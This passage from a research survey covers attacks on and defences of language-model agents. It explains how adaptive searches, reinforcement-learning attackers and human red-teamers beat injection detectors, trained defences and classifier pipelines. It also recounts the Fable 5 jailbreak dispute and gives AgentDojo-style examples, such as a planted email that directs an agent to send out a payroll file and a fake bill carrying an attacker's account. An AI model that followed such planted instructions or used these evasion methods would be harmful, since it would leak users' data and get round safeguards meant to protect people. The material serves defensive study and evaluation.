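| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

Spotlighting hardly helped Gemini even against the static attack. The 1% success rate for static attacks against Spotlighting came from a test on Meta-SecAlign, a model already trained to resist injections. With no defence, static attacks against GPT-5 Mini succeeded 0% of the time, while the search succeeded 75% of the time. A defence tested only on GPT-5 Mini with static attacks would therefore have looked perfect even if it did nothing.

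GPT-5 Mini was also harder to attack than the other models, and some defences seem to have made it harder still. Nasr and colleagues believe a larger search would break it too, but they didn't run one. PIGuard, the most resistant detector, nearly halved the number of harmless tasks the Gemini agent could complete.

People did better than the search. At least one participant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. But this compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. Only three participants attempted all 29. The best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

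Most individual human attempts failed. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions worked on any model. Attacks succeeded more often against some defences than against the undefended model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 43.7% of submissions beat spotlighting and 28.8% beat the same agent without it. Since participants chose what to attempt and how often, these rates are a poor measure of how good a defence is. The competition is better evidence that a working attack exists and that people can find it.

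The study left out agents that settle on a plan before they read any untrusted text. An injection can't change a plan that already exists, so the attacks could not have succeeded in most of the chosen scenarios. The failure of all 12 defences is therefore little evidence of how well this design works. Nasr and colleagues point out that such agents can handle only some kinds of task.

### Gradient attacks a year later

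Nasr and colleagues judged gradient attacks too unreliable to recommend. Their experiments offer little support for this, because they used GCG against only one defence, RPO, and it succeeded 96% of the time. Better evidence came in June 2026 from *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, which compared GCG with TAP, a search in which one language model writes attacks and another scores them. On a small Qwen model, TAP succeeded in 45.2% of cases and GCG in 24.1%. The paper attributes the difference to GCG's search being unstable under a reasonable computing budget.

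TAP also had a success rate of about 5% on GPT-5, or 30% when one success in four attempts was enough. It needed a capable attacker model that would write attacks, and some safety-trained models refused.

Results on Meta-SecAlign suggest that the problem lies more in how researchers run gradient attacks than in gradients themselves. GCG succeeded 47.1% of the time when Chen and colleagues tested it on their 70-billion-parameter model. The strongest gradient attacks in *Claudini* succeeded 82% to 100% of the time on instructions from the same benchmark. The tests may have differed in their details, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But surviving GCG at its default settings is only weak evidence that a defence is robust.

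### Training against fresh attacks

Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers failed partly because the attacks used in training didn't keep up with the model. In full adversarial training, the developer attacks the current version of the model at every step, trains it on the attacks that worked, and then attacks the new version. In mathematical terms, the goal is

minimise over the model's weights: average over examples of [ maximum over attacks of the loss ]

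where the loss is high when the model obeys the attacker. The inner maximum stands for the strongest attack on the current weights, and it has to be found again whenever the weights change. Nasr and colleagues note that in image research only this kind of training produced meaningful robustness, and only against the types of attack used in the loop.

Text requires much more computation. Running one GCG search for each of 19,000 training examples would take a data-centre processor about a year. *SecAlign* (2024), the paper on Meta-SecAlign's predecessor, suggested using optimised injections at every training step but didn't do so.

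Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, made adversarial training practical by searching for attacks without gradients. They used PAIR, which generates attacks with a language model, and trained on the strongest injection it found in 240 tries. They ran the searches for a whole batch of training examples at the same time.

They also corrected a flaw in the way Meta-SecAlign learns. Both methods start from a measure of how much more the new model favours the secure reply than a reference model does:

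m = β × [ log (new model's odds of secure over insecure reply) − log (reference model's odds) ]

The loss is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), and the constant β controls the strength of the comparison. Meta-SecAlign uses the undefended model's odds on the text with the injection as the reference. That model often gives the insecure reply a higher probability, so the new model can lower the loss by being only somewhat better. SecPO instead uses the undefended model's odds on the same text without the injection. Developers can calculate these odds during training because they inserted the injection themselves.

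Suppose, with invented numbers and β set to 1, that the undefended model's odds of giving the secure reply rather than the insecure one are 1 to 9 with the injection in its input and 99 to 1 without it. The new model's odds are now 9 to 1. If the reference is the undefended model with the injection, these odds are 81 times better, so the loss is only 0.01 and training has almost stopped. If the reference is the undefended model without the injection, they are 11 times worse, so the loss is 2.5 and the push towards the secure reply is about 75 times as strong.

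The results are the best evidence so far that training can help against adaptive attackers. With 800 tries, Nasr and colleagues' search succeeded in 8.8% of scenarios on a Qwen model trained this way, against 78.8% on the same model trained with Meta-SecAlign's method. *SecPO* shares an author with the paper that introduced the search, so the team presumably knew how to run it properly. The highest success rate across three adaptive attacks was 13.3%. Chen and colleagues found no noticeable loss of ability on nine benchmarks.

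If the test used the same 80 scenarios as Nasr and colleagues, which would fit the percentages, the attack worked in 7 of them instead of 63. With only 80 scenarios, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 17%.

The protection also has limits that these figures don't reflect. SecPO doesn't cover jailbreaks, and it assumes that the software always marks which text the model should trust. The main tests also exclude attackers who have the weights, on the grounds that gradient attacks produce gibberish that a perplexity filter can catch. But the team published the weights, and later searches have found attacks that such filters miss. An appendix reports better resistance to GCG, but the results on Meta-SecAlign show that GCG is a weak test.

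A related defence shows how much depends on the choice of adaptive attack. Peng, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *SecOPD*, train the model on its own replies to injected text, with feedback on every token:

feedback = log (undefended model's probability for the token, without the injection) − log (new model's probability, with the injection)

If a model answers the user and then obeys the attacker in the same reply, the training can encourage the first part and discourage the second, whereas Meta-SecAlign's method evaluates the reply as a whole.

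The tests used PISmith, which trains a new attacker model against each target by reinforcement learning. Given ten tries per example, PISmith beat the undefended model 97.9% of the time, Meta-SecAlign 94.0% and SecOPD 9.0%. A simpler adaptive attack had beaten the undefended model 99.0% of the time but Meta-SecAlign only 5.5%. Researchers who ran only the simpler attack could have reported that Meta-SecAlign passed an adaptive test, even though a better attacker beats it almost every time.

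### Defences that restrict the agent

Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against a much weaker attacker than the one Nasr and colleagues assumed. It didn't know which defence it faced, saw only whether its injections worked, and had six rounds to improve them. Even so, its success rate against PIGuard on a GPT-4o-mini agent was 28.0%, compared with zero for the static attack. Without any defence, the rate was 52.4%.

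The detectors did worst when the user let untrusted text determine the agent's actions, for example by asking it to do everything on an online to-do list, where an extra item doesn't have to look like an attack. On such tasks, attacks succeeded against PIGuard 54.2% of the time, compared with 17.3% when the user had specified exactly what to do.

Defences that limit what the agent may do held up better. Progent restricts the agent to the tools that the user's request seems to require. ROPE checks where the details of an important action came from, such as the account number for a payment, and normally blocks the action if they didn't come from the user. In every category of task, attacks succeeded at most 11% of the time against either defence. CaMeL, which also tracks where information came from, was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced task completion the most on four of the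 five models. Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most seven percentage points. *AutoDojo* shares some authors with ROPE, so an independent test would be useful.

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar result in a small preliminary test of a defence outside the model, where attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time before attackers adapted and 2.6% after.

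Ordinary program code can also enforce a rule that is precise enough. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker tried to extract secrets over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed, while a filter in the application's code let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. A program can search a reply for a particular password, but it has no comparable way to recognise dangerous advice.

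### When the grader is wrong

AgentDojo can check what an agent did, but jailbreak studies depend on judges, and attacks make judging harder because they produce strange text.

For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people labelled 6,642 replies that an automated judge had classified as harmful, and considered only 1,437 of them harmful. Four other judges, tested on an equal mix of harmful and harmless replies from this set, did little better than chance. The set left out plain refusals, which are easy to recognise, so these results don't show that judges are useless in general. But a study that uses such a judge would count the replies in this set as successful attacks.

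Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from these errors. Best-of-N sends a request up to 10,000 times with small random changes, and a single wrong verdict is enough to record a success. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate of all the attacks before correction and the lowest afterwards. The correction was

corrected success rate = measured rate × share of the judge's positive verdicts that are right

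This removes false alarms but doesn't add the successes that the judge missed, and some judges miss most of them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) found that a purpose-built classifier caught 97% of harmful replies, while three general chat models used as judges caught between 6% and 65%. If half of all replies were harmful, the measured success rate, including false alarms, would be about 58% with the classifier but only 3% or 4% with the worst chat model, which would make the defence look excellent.

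Attackers can also exploit the judge. In the same study, GCG reversed the classifier's verdict on 21 of 30 harmful replies that the classifier had flagged with high confidence. Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker raised its score against StruQ by repeating a string many times. This made the target likely to echo the string, but the echo was not evidence about how well the defence worked. They therefore checked every successful attack by hand.

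Peng and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if two judges, each asked three times, said yes every time. This rule guards against false alarms but probably misses some real successes, so the true attack success rate for SecOPD may be above 9.0%. The comparison with Meta-SecAlign is more reliable because the same rule applied to both.

### The case for partial defences

Defenders can reply that a breakable defence is still worth having, because few real attackers resemble the ones in these studies. A person who hides an instruction in a web page may never learn why it failed, and can't watch the agent's reasoning or read a detector's confidence score. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, and consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attackers as one component of a larger defence.

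In their data, the defences made attacks harder. The search needed a median of 14 queries for its first success on Llama 3.3, 37 on Meta-SecAlign (a version of the same model), and 45 on Llama 3.3 protected by PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios where the search never succeeded, so they understate the difficulty. Thirty extra queries barely hinder an attacker who can test on a private copy of the system, but they matter more if each one means sending another odd email to a company that may notice.

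The reply is weaker for defences that also fail against modest attackers. The attacker in *AutoDojo* had little information and few attempts, but it still beat PIGuard more than a quarter of the time. PIGuard roughly halved that attacker's success rate, but it also made the agent complete between a quarter and a half fewer harmless tasks. A company might get similar protection by giving the agent fewer tools.

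The argument is stronger for SecPO, which only slightly reduced the model's ability and stopped most attacks even after 800 tries. But an attacker who can send the same injection to thousands of agents may need it to work on only a few.

### What a convincing test requires

When a defence survives a test, researchers must report how hard the attackers tried. Nasr and colleagues' search usually kept improving for 100 to 200 queries, so a test with ten queries could badly overstate robustness. Researchers should report how the attack success rate grows with the number of attempts and give the attacker a full description of the defence.

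They also need evidence that the attack is strong. Breaking the undefended model isn't enough. The simpler attack in *SecOPD* did that 99.0% of the time and still missed the weakness in Meta-SecAlign. A better check is to run the attack on a similar defence that others have already broken. If it fails there too, its failure on the new defence is only weak evidence that the new defence is robust.

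The test should include several kinds of attack and report the worst result. For each model, it should also report the attack success rate without the defence, and the number of harmless tasks completed with and without the defence. If a model grades the attacks, people should check a sample of its verdicts, including some of the attacks it counted as failures.

*Claudini* proposes that every new defence should at least withstand attack programs written by AI agents, which are now cheap enough for most research groups. Nasr and colleagues still want people to attack defences too, and ask designers to publish them in a form that makes this easy. Chen and colleagues released SecPO's code, training data and weights in October 2026, so outsiders can now run the gradient attacks that its main tests left out.

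## Safeguards around deployed models

The defences in the previous section were mostly used alone, and they did not change while researchers attacked them. A company that runs a model as a service can combine several defences, watch how people use the model, and change the system when it learns of an attack.

### The layers

In a well-protected service, a safeguard classifier first screens the user's message for harmful requests. If the message gets through, the model may still refuse because of its safety training. If the model starts to answer, a classifier checks the reply as it appears and can cut it off. The company can later search its records for accounts that keep triggering the classifiers, and close those accounts. Many companies also run bug bounties, which pay outsiders to report ways around the safeguards, and then retrain the classifiers to block those methods.

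If three layers each missed 10% of attacks and their mistakes were unrelated, one attack in a thousand would get past all three. Real layers do worse because an attacker looks for inputs that defeat all of them at once.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how much some of the layers contribute at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They took a random sample of prompts that people had written to get past the company's safeguards and ran them on different versions of the system. A model with no safety training gave a harmful answer to about 16% of the prompts. The figure was this low because many of the attackers had reworded their questions until little harm was left in them. Safety training reduced it only to about 14%. Adding a classifier for the user's message cut it to 2%, and adding another for the reply cut it to 0.5%.

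### Classifiers trained from written rules

The classifiers get their name from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language that sorts content into permitted and forbidden categories. The rules for chemical weapons, for example, permit explanations of high-school chemistry but forbid help with purifying restricted chemicals. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for each category. Software then translates them, rewords them or rewrites them as known jailbreaks, and the classifiers learn from the results. To cover a new danger, the company can change the rules and generate new training data.

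Users expect to see a reply while the model is still writing it, so the output classifier can't wait for the end. After every token, it estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. Apart from a term that keeps training stable, the loss is

loss = −Σₜ log(probability given to the correct label after t tokens)

where the label, harmful or harmless, applies to the whole reply. This rewards the classifier for recognising a harmful reply early. When the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply.

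Sharma and colleagues aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which they define as methods that get detailed answers to the vast majority of questions in a dangerous field. They reason that someone without scientific training needs help with many steps and can't tell a right answer from a wrong one. Their most successful attacker got full answers to 60% of questions. At that rate, the chance of getting full answers to all ten steps of a project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%, if the steps are independent. The researchers stress that this kind of calculation is only illustrative. An attacker could also look up a missing step elsewhere.

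To test the classifiers, Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty on HackerOne, a platform for such programmes, and about 183 actively took part. They knew how the system was built and tried to get it to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for up to $15,000 per report. Anthropic estimated from usage logs that they spent 4,720 hours on this (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), which is why the paper's title refers only to "thousands of hours".

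None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gave. Nine met that standard on more than six questions, so the system did leak some harmful information. Many of the best-scoring reports exploited the grading, for instance with very long answers that happened to mention enough of the right terms. One report looked like a universal jailbreak until the team traced it to a software fault, which had let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier flagged a reply.

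The system that survived this test also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product. The paper's abstract reports much smaller increases, of 0.38 percentage points in refusals and 23.7% in computation, but these figures are for a later system whose rules covered only chemical weapons. That system blocked 95% of a large set of prepared jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers, but this was a static test and the system did not go through a bounty. In January 2025, Anthropic's practical system was therefore not the one that had withstood determined attackers.

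### Checking the question and the answer together

A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, reported a system meant to do both. They first ran more attacks on the older design and found two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter a request in harmless-looking pieces through a longer text, so that the input classifier missed it. An attacker could also have the model word its answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that saw only the answer.

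Their remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it. This needed 50% more computation than the two classifiers it replaced, so the team put a much cheaper check in front of it. The check is a linear probe, which takes the activations that the protected model has already computed and adds them up with learned weights:

score = w · activations + b

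For a model with 27 billion weights, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion weights needs about eight billion. During training, they averaged the score over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token could not set off an alarm. If the probe's score is high, the software runs the exchange classifier as well and combines the two:

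final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × classifier's score

Only about 5.5% of traffic reaches this second stage. Combining a probe with a separate classifier was also more accurate than using either alone in tests on old jailbreaks, because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The team compared four designs. A high-risk flaw is a method that gets a protected model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

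| Design | Computation (older design = 100) | High-risk flaws | Queries by red-teamers | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small, then large exchange classifier | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

Participants found four methods that got the model to answer all eight questions under the oldest design, and these took 27 hours on average to find. They found one such method against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours, and none against the last design in an estimated 1,736 hours. The last design refused about one request in 2,000 and used a small fraction of the computation that the earlier designs needed.

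The cost clearly fell, but the counts of flaws are too small to rank the newer designs. At the oldest design's rate, 198,000 queries would turn up 3.7 flaws on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had eight flaws in almost a million queries, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps.

Whether anyone finds a universal jailbreak also depends on who is looking. Nobody in the bounty found one for the third design, but according to a footnote, expert red-teamers outside the bounty did, with a lot of effort and automated tools. In February 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) announced an automated search that can produce universal jailbreaks against even the best-defended systems.

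### Monitoring across queries

An automated search for inputs that evade a deployed classifier usually fails many times before it succeeds, and every blocked attempt leaves a record. A classifier that judges each exchange separately doesn't use that record, but a provider that reviews an account's whole history can intervene before the search succeeds.

The bounty figures suggest how visible this could be. On the oldest of the four designs, red-teamers sent about 53,000 queries for every high-risk flaw they found. By contrast, if the classifiers flag 0.05% of harmless requests at random, an ordinary user who sends a thousand requests has about a 1 in 6,000 chance of collecting five or more flags. A provider could therefore review accounts after a handful of flags without troubling many ordinary users.

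Some users trigger false alarms more often than others. A chemist or a security engineer may trigger the classifiers every working day, so either a person has to review the case or the provider has to know who the customer is. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts, so the provider has to link related queries across accounts, which is hard to do well. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (2026) argues against relying on systems that group similar queries and judge each group as a whole.

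This kind of monitoring requires companies to keep people's conversations. When Anthropic released its Fable 5 model in June 2026, it began storing all traffic on models of that class for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. It said it was doing this to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests. The company promised not to train models on the data, to log every time an employee looked at it, and to delete it after the 30 days in almost all cases. It also admitted that the policy hurt its relationships with customers.

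An attacker can avoid this monitoring by running the search on their own copy of an open model. But suffixes found this way now rarely transfer to the best closed models, so an attacker who wants to optimise against a particular company's classifiers will generally have to query those classifiers.

### Do jailbroken models lose their abilities?

The model may answer badly even when an attack gets through. Many jailbreaks make it read a request in cipher or reply in a strange format, which takes up effort that would otherwise go into the problem. Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with a set of graduate-level science questions. Its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and 49% with the other. If every jailbreak lowered accuracy like this, companies could count the loss as one more layer of protection.

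Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, tested that idea at Anthropic in May 2026. They collected 28 jailbreaks, mostly from bounty participants and professional red-teamers, and applied them to harmless questions from five sets, mainly in biology. Harmless questions have known answers, and the models would answer them anyway, so any drop in accuracy comes from the jailbreak. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a determined attacker would. They then calculated

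relative loss = (accuracy without jailbreak − accuracy with jailbreak) ÷ accuracy without jailbreak

Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, lost 33.1% on average (20.4 percentage points). Claude Opus 4.6, set to reason at maximum effort before answering, lost 7.7% (7.1 percentage points).

Much of the difference comes from ciphers, which 19 of the 28 jailbreaks use. Opus 4.5 could decode several that Haiku 4.5 could not, and in the transcripts the team checked, models that decoded a question properly were much more likely to answer it correctly. Models lost more accuracy with jailbreaks that added more text.

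This penalty is small for optimised attacks. GCG suffixes barely reduced accuracy on any of the models, presumably because they leave the question in plain words. An attack found by automated search against Anthropic's classifiers reduced the accuracy of Opus 4.6 at maximum effort by only 2%. An attacker would choose a jailbreak that works and preserves most of the model's accuracy, so the 7.7% average overstates the protection.

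Improvements between models can also outweigh a small relative loss from jailbreaking. Under the average jailbreak, Opus 4.6 at maximum effort still scored higher on all five sets than Sonnet 4.5 did without a jailbreak.

Jailbreaks may still give some protection on harder work by making models less capable. The average loss across the models was 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mostly needed recall. In a preliminary trial, a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training carried out a longer task with tools, and a selection of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40%. Five sets of questions are too few to establish the pattern, and all the models come from one company. Most of the 28 jailbreaks also don't get past Anthropic's current classifiers. Zhu and colleagues conclude that a developer's argument for releasing a model should not rely on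 jailbreaks making it less capable. Their data support this, since a developer can't know in advance which jailbreak an attacker will use.

### The suspension of Fable 5

In June 2026, a government forced a model off the market because of a jailbreak. Anthropic had released two versions of the same model on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of approved organisations for defensive work. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra classifiers. In fewer than 5% of sessions, these flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, and an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

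Anthropic had set the classifiers to catch many requests that were probably harmless. It calls this a safety margin, because a jailbreak that gets only slightly past the classifiers still won't obtain dangerous material. Before the launch, outside testers in a bounty programme had found no universal jailbreak in over 1,000 hours, although AISI had made progress towards one in a short test.

On 12 June, the US Commerce Department ordered the company to stop giving foreign nationals access to either model, wherever they were. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order came in a letter that gave no details of the security concern. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

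In a letter seen by Reuters, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use Anthropic's models (Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026). The next day, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, gave the administration's account of the jailbreak. In a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he wrote that a trusted partner had got past the guardrails separating Fable from the cyber abilities of Mythos, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Sacks considered any bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon serious by definition.

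In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that unlocked the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said officials had called without giving details and asked it to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

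Anthropic described the jailbreak as narrow and said it essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Unlike an optimised string, this looks like an ordinary request. The demonstration Anthropic reviewed identified a few minor flaws that were already known. The company argued that if one narrow jailbreak were enough reason to recall a model, nobody could release a new model.

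Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave more detail. Amazon's researchers had got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code.

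That comparison is good evidence that the results in Amazon's report would have given an attacker little new. It doesn't show how much further the same method could have gone, and the officials claimed that it could go further. In the press accounts, neither they nor Sacks gave an example of Fable doing something that weaker models can't. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had not sent the decision to other agencies for review because the rules did not require it.

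Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. The company says that CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Lutnick told the company in a letter of 30 June, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), that it no longer needed a licence. He confirmed the change publicly, as Bove (2026) reported in Fortune, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

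The 99% figure applies to one known method, and an attacker who adapts would try another. It is also per attempt, so someone who keeps trying has a better than 1% chance of success. Anthropic adds that whatever gets through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. Still, a fast patch works much better alongside monitoring that detects failed attempts.

The dispute was partly about what "serious" should mean, and no agreed scale existed. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many different tasks it works for, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easily someone could find it. The Fable jailbreak would score low on the first two criteria according to Anthropic's evidence but high on both according to the officials' account,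 so a common scale would not have settled the argument without agreed tests. Anthropic also opened a bounty for cyber jailbreaks and set up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

Fable's biology classifier blocked so much legitimate work that Anthropic rewrote its rules with expert advice and retrained it. Anthropic reports that the new version flags far fewer harmless requests and still catches dangerous ones.

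### Results from official testers

AISI has attacked the safeguards of most leading companies, usually with their cooperation. By the time of its December 2025 trends report, summarised in UKTN's *AI safeguards 'improving' but still 'vulnerable', report finds* (2025), it had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold, and protection varied between companies.

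Later results for cybersecurity were less encouraging. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that AISI developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 in six hours. It worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times in response, but AISI could not confirm that the final version was effective because the version it received was misconfigured.

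The next model, GPT-5.6, did no better in this respect. OpenAI published the model's safety report on 9 July 2026, after the US government had asked it to limit the first release to vetted partners (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). According to a summary by the security company Penligent, AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours. The testers had much more information about the system than an ordinary user would, so these times are a poor guide to how long an outsider would need.

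Three weeks later, the research organisation FAR.AI published *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), which estimates what an attack would cost. FAR.AI tried to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models under identical conditions. It found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol below an estimated $14,000. The safeguards on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed, and the costs differed more than a hundredfold across the four models.

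The two results on GPT-5.6 are compatible. AISI had skilled staff and inside information, while FAR.AI's figure is a lower limit on the price for an attacker with neither. OpenAI may also have patched some of AISI's methods between the two results. A price of $14,000 would deter a curious teenager but not a criminal group or a state.

The gap between companies in how well their models resist jailbreaks seems to come mainly from how much they spend on safeguards. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by Davies, the head of AISI's red team, compared models' scores on ability tests with their resistance to jailbreaks. Ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097), so companies can't expect their models to become harder to jailbreak simply by becoming more capable.

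## Agents that can act: experiments and incidents

When a chatbot obeys a planted instruction, a person still has to read its output and act on it, but an agent can act by itself. The model writes a command, ordinary software runs it with the user's permissions, and the result goes back into the model's input before it chooses the next command. That result may be an email or a web page written by a stranger. Because the model receives it in the same sequence of tokens as the user's request, the stranger's words can influence what the agent does next.

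Greshake and colleagues analysed this problem in early 2023, when few such products existed. They compared letting a model process retrieved text to running a program from an unknown source. An attacker can plant text on a website for a search to find, send it by email, or trick someone into pasting it into a chatbot. They expected consequences including data theft, fraud, false summaries, and computer worms that would spread when an assistant copied the attacker's text into the emails it sent. None of this requires an optimisation algorithm, and Greshake and colleagues thought such attacks would be attractive because they require little skill.

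### One hostile email

Suppose Maria runs a small accounting firm and uses an AI agent that can read her email, search her files and send messages. She asks it to summarise her new mail. One email looks like a notice from a supplier, but it contains an instruction for whoever processes the message to send the firm's payroll file to an outside address.

| What happens | What could stop it |
|---|---|
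| The email reaches Maria's inbox | A detector that recognises planted instructions |
| The software puts the email into the model's input | A design that keeps strangers' text away from the model that chooses actions |
| The model treats the text as an instruction and writes a command to find the payroll file | Training that teaches the model to ignore instructions in data |
| The software opens the file | Permissions that cover only email during this task |
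| The model writes a command to send the file, and the software sends it | No sending tool for a summary task, a block on unknown recipients, or a question to Maria |
| The assistant gives Maria a normal summary of her mail | A log or alert that doesn't depend on the assistant's own account |

Detectors and training make the model less likely to follow the email's instructions, but attackers who adapt have beaten most of these defences. Permissions and blocks on recipients still work when the model follows the instructions, because ordinary software enforces these limits.

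The attack needs private data, text from a stranger and a way to send information out, a combination Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta. Removing any one of the three would have protected the payroll file. The car dealer whose chatbot promised a refund was attacked by the person typing to it, whereas Maria did nothing unusual and may never find out about the attack.

### AgentDojo

Much of the controlled evidence comes from AgentDojo (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the simulated workplace that researchers also use to test defences. It has 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs each task with every goal in its environment.

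| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack (team messages, web pages) | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel bookings | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The main attack was a handwritten message telling the agent that another task had to come first. It succeeded against GPT-4o in 47.7% of cases when it correctly named both the user and the model, and in 45.8% when it left the names out. Getting either name wrong roughly halved the success rate, so an attacker who doesn't know the names does better to leave them out.

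Success depended heavily on the task. The attack success rate was 92% in the Slack environment, probably because attackers there controlled much of the text that the agent read. Attacks never achieved one travel goal, which required the agent to book the most expensive hotel in Paris and also email the user's personal information to the attacker. The agent often did only one of the two.

Among 2024 models, those better at ordinary tasks tended to be easier to attack. Weak models often failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's, so their low attack success rates were weak evidence of security.

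### Optimised injections

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* tested optimised text on 80 of AgentDojo's pairs. The GCG version kept the attacker's request in plain words and placed 15 optimised tokens on each side of it. The target string was a sentence in which the agent agrees to the request. Targeting the tool command worked less well, because commands are long and a single wrong symbol can break them.

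The optimised tokens helped. On Qwen3-4B, a plain request succeeded about a quarter of the time in the Slack environment and almost never in Workspace or Travel, while GCG and TAP both did much better overall. But the gradient contributed little to GCG's success. When the researchers replaced the gradient-based choices with random ones, the success rate on two of the environments was about 33%, compared with 25% using the gradient. Nurlanov and colleagues had found the same for jailbreaks.

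TAP, in which one language model writes the attacks, was also faster than GCG. A search for one pair took about 0.6 hours with TAP and 1.5 with GCG. A search for a universal injection, which has to work across many tasks, took 2.4 hours with TAP and 21.9 with GCG.

The texts that TAP found suggest why readable attacks do well against agents. On the small Qwen model, a false claim of authority was often enough. Such claims mostly failed against GPT-5, and the attacks that succeeded looked like material that belonged in the task. One was a bill with the attacker's account number in the payment details. Another presented the attacker's request as a step the agent had to complete before creating a calendar event. The false bill is hard to catch with a filter that looks for text trying to override the user, because it differs from a real bill only in the account to be paid.

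Some attacks on GPT-5 also failed because it requested more details before acting, and an attacker who planted text in advance can't reply. This protection might disappear in a product marketed as working without asking questions.

### Two public competitions

In March and April 2025, the testing company Gray Swan held a competition to find weaknesses in AI agents, together with the UK's AI Security Institute and several AI companies. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get 22 models to break their rules in 44 simulated settings, for prizes worth $171,800. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and every model broke its rules at least once in every setting.

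Participants could attack through the chat or through material that the agent read.

| Goal | Success through the chat | Success through planted text |
|---|---|---|
| Leaking confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All goals | 5.7% | 27.1% |

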